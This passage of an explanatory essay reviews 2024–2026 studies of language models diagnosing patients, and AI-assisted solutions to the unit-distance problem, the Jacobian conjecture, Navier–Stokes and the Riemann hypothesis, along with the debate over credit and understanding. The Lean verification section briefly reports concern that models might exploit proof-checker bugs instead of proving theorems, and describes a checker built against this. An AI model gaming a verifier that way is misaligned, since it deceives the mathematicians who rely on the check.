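A vignette is a written patient case used to test diagnosis without a real patient, usually without answer choices. The cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the kind on which INTERNIST-1 was tested in 1982, are among the hardest. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave 143 recent ones to OpenAI's o1-preview in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of them and put it first in 52%. It did about as well on cases published after its training data ended, so memorization probably does not explain the score.

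### Doctors with a language model

If a model is good at vignettes, a doctor who can consult it should be good at them too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested this with 50 doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, while the rest had only the usual sources. Each doctor had an hour for up to six vignettes. The vignettes came from Berner and colleagues' 1994 study of diagnostic programs and had never been released publicly. Graders gave points for the diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps.

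The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% using a prompt the researchers had written.

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told *The New York Times* that the doctors had disregarded the model's output when it contradicted their own views. His colleague Jonathan Chen said that many had treated it like a search engine, asking narrow questions instead of pasting in the whole case. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since a model readily lists every finding for and against a diagnosis and a hurried doctor may not. Even so, the trial gives strong reason not to assume that a doctor using a model will perform at least as well as the model alone.

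The result was somewhat different for treatment decisions, where doctors using GPT-4 did almost as well as the model alone. On five vignettes from another study, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, against 34% for doctors without it and 42% for GPT-4 alone. The doctors therefore gained most of the model's advantage, but that advantage was only eight points at the time. On the same five cases, o1-preview later scored 86%.

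### Emergency cases from hospital records

Brodeur, Buckley and their colleagues also used the records of real patients, chosen at random, from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each case, OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses using only what the record contained by then. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told who had written them, and usually could not tell. The table gives the share of 79 cases in which a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

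| Moment | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First examination by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better doctor shrank from nine patients on arrival to three on admission. *Science* published the study in April 2026 with slightly different figures. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives 67% for the model and 55% for the doctors, and M3 Global Research reports 76 patients.

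Rodman, who also worked on this study, told NPR that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). The records were more realistic than vignettes, because nobody had tidied them up or removed irrelevant details. But the model had only the text, and, as in the Leeds trial of 1971, people had already examined the patients and decided what to write down. The two doctors in the comparison, both specialists in internal medicine (Fortune, 2026), were also reading about patients they had not met. The researchers pointed out that emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment at once and who can go home.

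The preprint overstated its results by describing the model as superhuman in every experiment. The model did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than doctors did, and its lead over doctors on the six vignettes from the 1994 study fell just short of statistical significance. The version published in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman" from its title.

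### AMIE, from actors to patients

None of these tests required the model to talk to a patient. Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to interview patients by text. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), Tu, Palepu and colleagues had AMIE and 20 primary care doctors interview actors trained to play patients in 149 scenarios. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy, and the actors preferred it on 24 of 26. Doctors don't usually interview patients by typing, which gave AMIE an advantage. By August 2026 Google had a version that held video consultations, though still in simulated settings (Palepu, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, 2026).

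Actors have a script and know which symptoms matter, whereas real patients may be vague, anxious or worried about something other than the reason they gave for the appointment. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess therefore ran a prospective study, which follows patients from the moment a tool is used. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each chat and could stop it. The patient's own doctor received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment.

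Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. Other doctors, who did not know which plans were AMIE's, rated its diagnoses about as good as those of the patients' doctors, but its plans for tests and treatment as less practical and less cost-effective.

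The figure of 88 may be too high. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a doctor's judgement, often that of the doctor who had been sent AMIE's list. If the list influenced that judgement, it would have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. AMIE did nearly as well on the cases that a test had confirmed, so the effect was probably not large.

No supervisor had to stop a chat on safety grounds, which is encouraging, but if 3% of chats were dangerous, 100 in a row would still be safe about one time in twenty. The patients were also a selected group, because the clinic had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats,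 and that the study had no comparison group.

### How Microsoft's sequential test works

AMIE chose its own questions but could not order tests. Nori and colleagues wanted to measure both skills, so they turned 304 of the *New England Journal*'s cases into a benchmark called SDBench. A doctor or a program takes each case as follows:

1. It reads a summary of two or three sentences, such as that a man in Argentina has a fever and low blood oxygen.
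2. It can ask questions, order tests or commit itself to a diagnosis. It gets only one diagnosis.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and releases only the findings requested. It refuses vague requests, so "blood work" gets nothing and a named test gets a result.
4. Another program adds up the costs. A round of questions counts as a visit and costs $300, and each test has a price from an American hospital group's list.
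5. A third program, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be much the same.

The published cases did not include results for every test a player might order. At first the gatekeeper replied that missing results were unavailable, but the player could tell from this that the test was not relevant to the diagnosis. The team then had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Doctors checked 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. The doctors also graded 112 of the final diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five.

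Microsoft's own system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), prompts a single language model to play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of three likely diseases, the second chooses the tests that would best distinguish them, and the third argues against the top-ranked disease. The fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 model pointed to a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and gave the wrong diagnosis. When o3 played the five roles, it considered poisons available in a hospital, and its question about hand sanitiser revealed that the man had drunk some. A blood test confirmed this, bringing the total cost to $795.

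Nori and colleagues recruited 21 experienced generalist doctors from the United States and Britain for comparison. The doctors took about 12 minutes per case.

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

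In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the doctors' rate, and was also more cost-effective. The results support both claims, but for different versions of the system. The version that reached 85.5% spent more than twice as much as the doctors, while the version that spent less than the doctors scored about 80%.

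The cost control is probably the more useful part of the design, because language models tend to order too much without it. In the 200 cases studied in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026), the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those the doctors chose. In Microsoft's table, o3 on its own cost 2.6 times as much as the doctors.

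### What references did to the gap

The 2025 comparison had an obvious weakness because the doctors could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the cases and their answers are online, but acknowledged that doctors at work are free to look things up.

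In October 2026 *Science* published a new version of the study. In the new version, some doctors could use textbooks and online references, and there were additional, more typical cases from emergency departments. The 2026 scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Study and cases | Doctors' conditions | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Gap in points | Ratio |
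|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases | No references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 | 4.3 |
| 2026, journal cases | No references | 83% | 22% | 61 | 3.8 |
| 2026, journal cases | With references | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | Individual doctors | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |

When doctors were allowed to use their books, the gap between them and MAI-DxO on the journal's cases shrank by about a quarter. On the emergency cases the gap was about half what it had been in 2025, mainly because the doctors did much better on ordinary illnesses. MAI-DxO still had a large lead in every comparison. But the claim that it was "four times better than doctors" was based on doctors working under conditions they would never meet in practice, on cases an editor had chosen for their difficulty.

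The new results also raise the question of whether the underlying model or the orchestrator had beaten the doctors. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt got 78.9% of the journal cases right at about $8,400 each. Adding the orchestrator's five roles raised accuracy by about four points and saved about $3,000 per case, but made little difference to accuracy or cost on the emergency cases. The roles helped the newer GPT-5.5 much more on the journal cases, raising its accuracy from 72% to almost 87%, but it scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without them. Most of the performance therefore comes from the underlying models, and the orchestrator is useful mainly for improving accuracy on hard cases and reducing cost.

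### "Medical superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the 2025 result "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence", according to *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company's 2026 announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, defined the term as the ability to outperform the strongest human-run health systems in both reasoning and coordination at every stage of care.

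By that definition, Microsoft should have compared the model with a good hospital, but it used a generalist working alone. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist rather than expect to name the disease unaided. INTERNIST-1 had faced a harder comparison in 1982, against the journal's invited discussants. Nori and colleagues replied that no single doctor could be expected to master cases from the whole of medicine, and that AI combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. They left open whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital team. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the experiment and a good explanation of why the model won, but it does not justify the word "superintelligence" as Microsoft defines it.

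SDBench's gatekeeper also answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question, as a real patient might. Nori and colleagues said they could not measure the rate of false positives because none of the original 304 cases involved a healthy patient or a trivial complaint. The test ends with the diagnosis, so it does not measure whether patients would live longer or recover sooner.

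Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess, though it has not given a start date. Patients who agree will talk to the system while receiving their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' own. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health work, expects it to be the largest study of its kind. Using real patients instead of the gatekeeper will address one of the main objections. But because the patients will be treated as usual whatever the system recommends, the study cannot show whether following its recommendations would improve their health.

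Doctors' organisations have objected to the comparison itself. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies said that portraying AI as smarter than doctors diminishes their expertise. That would be a poor reason to reject an accurate measurement, but the measurements have limits, which are a better reason to reject them.

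### A warning light in Nairobi

The best evidence on what happens when clinicians use a language model with real patients comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. It randomly assigned some clinicians to have a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to read the record as the clinician filled it in. The tool showed a green, yellow or red light depending on whether it found a problem, but the clinician made every decision.

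Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The reviewers did not see the patients, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping rather than care. When staff later contacted patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, which is not a significant difference.

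The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues had to decide whether to ask for help and what to ask. AI Consult checked every visit and interrupted only when it found a possible problem, much like Clement McDonald's reminder program of the 1970s. This difference in design is a plausible reason why the AI Consult group benefited and the doctors in the Goh trial hardly did, though the two studies also differed in their clinicians, their patients and what they measured.

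### Patients who ask a model directly

Many people consult a language model about their health without seeing a doctor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, tested how well this works. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a young man who develops a terrible headache on a night out. Each person had to say what might be wrong and whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Some could use one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine.

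Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was less often than the control group, and they were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, people left out important symptoms and did not always pick the right condition when a model mentioned it among others. The models also reacted strongly to small differences in wording. When two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

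Bean and colleagues then had another language model play the user. These simulated users did much better than the real ones, and their results predicted real users' results poorly. This matters for SDBench, where a language model plays the patient. The three models in the study dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But AMIE's results with real patients are a better reason for optimism than results from simulated cases, because AMIE led the conversation and kept asking questions until it had the information it needed.

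### Utah's prescribing pilots

Regulators have to decide what a system may do before the evidence is complete. Utah first let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for patients with chronic conditions, where a doctor has already made the diagnosis. On 5 October 2026 it went further and began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and supervision loosens in stages:

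- A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions after the system has made them.
- After that, a doctor checks a sample each week.

Utah requires the system to keep satisfying a doctor who reviews its decisions, but not to outperform doctors, on a task where a mistake is unlikely to do serious harm. Five hundred patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. Even if the system made no serious errors in that group, its true rate of serious error could still be about one in 170. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but a system that diagnosed chest pain would need a much larger trial before anyone could sensibly reduce supervision to a weekly sample.

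## Open problems solved by AI and the dispute over their meaning, 2025 to 2026

Anyone who announces a solution to an open problem needs a proof and must also know the problem's history well enough to say that nobody has solved it before. In October 2025, three months after language models reached gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems of Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. His post got the history wrong. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website.

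Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, accepted that the model had only found existing solutions, but said this was useful because the literature is hard to search. He had a point, since an old paper may state a result in terms that a later reader would not think to look for. But Weil had presented GPT-5's success in finding published proofs as success in inventing new ones, which is a different task.

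### Two counterexamples

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that was still open. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid until points a knight's move apart are at distance 1 raises the count to 288, because a point in the middle then has eight partners instead of four. Larger grids allow still better choices of distance. Erdős conjectured that as *n* grows, no arrangement does essentially better than these grids, and the model proved that some do. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's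 *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move points. One such rule sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial rule, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks a small region around each point, and for the first rule it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes the original one.

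By July 2026 work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which refutes it in three or more dimensions but not in two. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant and then finds two points that the rule sends to the same place, since no reverse rule could send that place back to both points. Mathematicians could therefore accept the result without trusting the model or a long chain of reasoning. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that this one was extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

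### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own square, its value at time *t* is 1/(1 − *t*). It reaches 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 100 at *t* = 0.99, and is undefined at *t* = 1. In a fluid, viscosity counteracts such growth, but nobody could prove whether it always prevents a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, offering $1 million for an answer.

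On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a singularity can occur in the Navier–Stokes equations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, found the proof. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium problems. It set the agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and they had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours later. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages about this problem alone. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Willison calculated that the output for all the problems would have cost about $15 million at Astra's public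 prices.

The proof allowed for an outside force acting on the fluid, as the prize rules do. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, also relying heavily on AI, proved the stronger result that a singularity can form without an outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao 2026) outlines their strategy. They first use a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales as the singularity approaches. They then use exact estimates to prove that a true solution lies close to it. Mathematicians had expected that this approach might work.

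OpenAI had published both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two do not correspond, according to the summary of their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but it does not guarantee the written argument, which is what someone would read to learn why a singularity forms.

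### From an August headline to a proof in November

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Riemann extended this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. He proposed that the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from some easily found points called trivial zeros.

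The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* is less than (√*x* × ln *x*) / (8π) for every *x* above a few thousand. For a million this limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130. Counting the primes confirms the limit for a million, and the hypothesis, if true, would guarantee it for every larger number.

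In August 2026 Anthropic announced progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. People had proved that at least 41.6% of the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Howlett (2026), in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, reports that Claude first gave up on the hypothesis itself. It then tried 650 ideas that failed, giving parts of the work to 60 copies of itself, while Anthropic's staff did little beyond encouraging it to keep going. The headline was right that the hypothesis remained unsolved. Even a result of 100% would not have proved it, because a few zeros off the line would not lower the percentage when infinitely many are on it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was impressed by the new idea but saw no way for such approaches to prove the hypothesis.

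On 20 November, three months after that headline, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Maynard had been discussing one family of methods, so his judgement may still be correct, but forecasts about the date did worse. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of successful forecasters had given AI a 10% chance of solving any further Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

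Alpöge worked with Claude for months, repeatedly steering it with his own knowledge of number theory. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of a paper he released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note.

### What the 17 million lines establish

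A proof checker does not test whether a formal statement says what mathematicians meant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained this problem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on his blog, Xena, eight days before Alpöge's release. His example is a faulty statement of Fermat's last theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and setting a, b and c to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, though it cannot be proved. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because a badly chosen definition could make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivially true.

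Buzzard had in mind the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released at once in October, a little under half of them with Lean code. For about 38 papers, the code did not even state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have thought it did.

He proposed four questions for anyone judging such a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them for Alpöge's proof within a day:

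1. Is the formal statement correct? Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled all of it without errors.
3. Does the code prove that statement? The checkers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, out of reach of any definitions in Alpöge's code. Two independent programs then confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.
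4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, its small trusted core, accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. They worked on an exported copy that contained no code to run, so even malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

The independent checkers mattered because AI had made the fourth question harder to dismiss. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. People began to worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, although Breitner had seen no model do this unless asked. He therefore wrote a checker called con-leche, which was ready just in time for the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

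Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. The files prove five theorems, which also cover the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of related functions. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, and its proof could be wrong only if all the checkers, including one with a proof of its own reliability, had missed the same error.

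On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five statements, and six checkers accepted it in a run of about five hours. This added little to the certainty of the result. Its main value is that far more people can run the check themselves, and that anyone looking for the ideas has much less to search. (There is also an edition of about 300,000 lines that its makers intended to be more readable.)

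Finding those ideas will still take time. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with help from three companies' AI tools. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, but proves none of them outright.

A proof written without AI fared worse. Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who believed he had proved the same hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. Masullo's draft was far easier for people to read than Alpöge's Lean files but much harder to verify.

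### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that language models could now solve major problems in many fields, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

The medallists argued that famous problems had been landmarks because a solution was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Other mathematicians would discuss those methods for years, simplify them and connect them to earlier work, until students could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore a proxy for understanding. In the medallists' view, companies that race to produce answers can use up the problems without producing that understanding, and students lose questions on which they might have developed their skills.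 The medallists also complained that hurried announcements left no time to write the proofs up properly or to credit the people whose work the proofs used.

Tao, who signed the declaration, had made the same argument about Navier–Stokes before anyone announced a solution. On 3 September, he wrote that engineers already knew how to simulate fluids and that an answer would not transform weather forecasting (Tao, 2026). In his view, mathematicians wanted to solve the problem mainly for the progress that would follow, and an AI solution in the wrong form might prevent that progress.

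In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain why solving a problem and understanding it used to go together. They distinguish a proof in the logical sense, a series of steps that a machine can check, from a proof in the intelligible sense, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. Until recently, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without having most of an intelligible one, so mathematicians rarely had to choose between them. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has supplied an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution.

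That conclusion depends on a demanding definition of "solution". Mathematicians count the four colour theorem as solved, although its computer calculations of 1976 gave people little insight, so the link was already imperfect before language models. Still, the medallists are right that AI has weakened it a great deal, and the Riemann proof, which appeared ten weeks after their declaration, is the clearest example so far. On the day of its release, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. He put a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, first and the Riemann proof last. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written the Euler proof with heavy AI assistance, in a form that people could read. AI had played a large part in both proofs, so the difference came from how much work people had put into explaining each result before releasing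 it.

### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) he describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want understanding and treat problems as a means to it, to those who want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He did not want to tell many of his colleagues, and himself, that their temperament was wrong. He agreed, though, that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem by writing out the cubes and taking the differences between them, then the differences between those. He got nowhere, but he understood such sequences much better when he later studied them at school.

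If Gowers is right, the declaration describes the purpose of mathematics for only some mathematicians. But his reply does not make AI's success less painful for the others. Someone who loves solving problems may lose more when a machine solves them first than someone who mainly wants to understand the answers.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". His reply is the first of *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He argues that standards of proof and understanding have changed before, as geometric constructions gave way to symbols and then to computer-assisted proofs. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs no one person can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages.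 If proofs by machines are too long to study in full, mathematicians will have to decide which parts are worth understanding, and Nguyen thinks that may be healthy. He adds that if a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, that is a discovery about the problem.

Nguyen also compares unaided problem solving to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now done by satellite. This is his weakest argument. Sailors only wanted to know where they were, and satellites give them that. The comparison works only if mathematicians likewise only want to know what is true, which the medallists deny. His point about long proofs is much stronger, because it shows that mathematicians have tolerated partial understanding for decades without thinking that it destroyed their subject.

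The second response came from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agreed that mathematics is about understanding but was "completely dissatisfied" with the declaration. He wrote that companies have commercial aims, so it is naive to complain that they do not share mathematicians' aims. He mainly criticized the profession, in which universities judge young researchers by their lists of publications, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. In his view, mathematicians had rewarded output for decades and were now blaming machines for being good at producing it. He thought that 25 people with such influence had wasted a chance to demand changes in how mathematicians are hired and promoted. He also saw no reason to assume that AI would become extremely good at proving theorems without getting better at anything else that mathematicians value.

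Doğan's criticism does not refute the medallists, since AI can make a bad incentive worse. But it does show that AI companies did not invent the practice of counting theorems, and that much of the problem would remain even if they showed restraint.

Hales, who spent eleven years formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture, takes a different view in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). He values mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. By that standard, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a success even before anyone understands it. András Juhász of Oxford, in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

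### Who gets the credit

The Navier–Stokes result also caused a dispute about credit. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on related equations for almost a year, with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They were building on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao describes as a way of constructing singularities by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster.

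Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. According to his account, quoted by Willison, he got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. It added that the two sets of proofs differed significantly. OpenAI offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement and to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

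Even if no data passed between them, the rumour was useful, because someone who knows that a problem has just been solved knows that it is worth spending millions of dollars on. OpenAI's agents found their own proof, but the rumour influenced the company's timing, and a fair description of the milestone should mention this.

Mathematicians had already tried to set rules. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves credit for people. Companies do not follow it. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic names Claude as an author. It also reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI.

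Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defends the human-only rule for science in general, arguing that an author has to answer for the work and a program cannot bear moral responsibility for it. This is a good reason to require a human name on a paper, but it does not settle who found the proof. If Alpöge alone had signed the Riemann proof, readers would have known whom to ask about mistakes but would have been misled about how it was found.

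In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving people no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if they did it by hand. They would still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. This would reward the abilities that remain scarce, but the same work would earn less credit each year as the tools improved, which seems unfair to someone who did it unaided.

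### The Leibniz Prize criteria applied to 2026

The Leibniz Prize required an important theorem and a sophisticated proof in which the computer did more than assist. These criteria are a useful test because they long predate the systems of 2026.

| Result | Importance of the theorem | Sophistication of the proof | Computer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Well known, but less so than the others | Needed expert reviewers | Found the proof |
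| Jacobian | A long-standing conjecture | Very quick to verify | Found the counterexample |
| Navier–Stokes | A Millennium problem | High | Found the proof in days, after people chose the problem |
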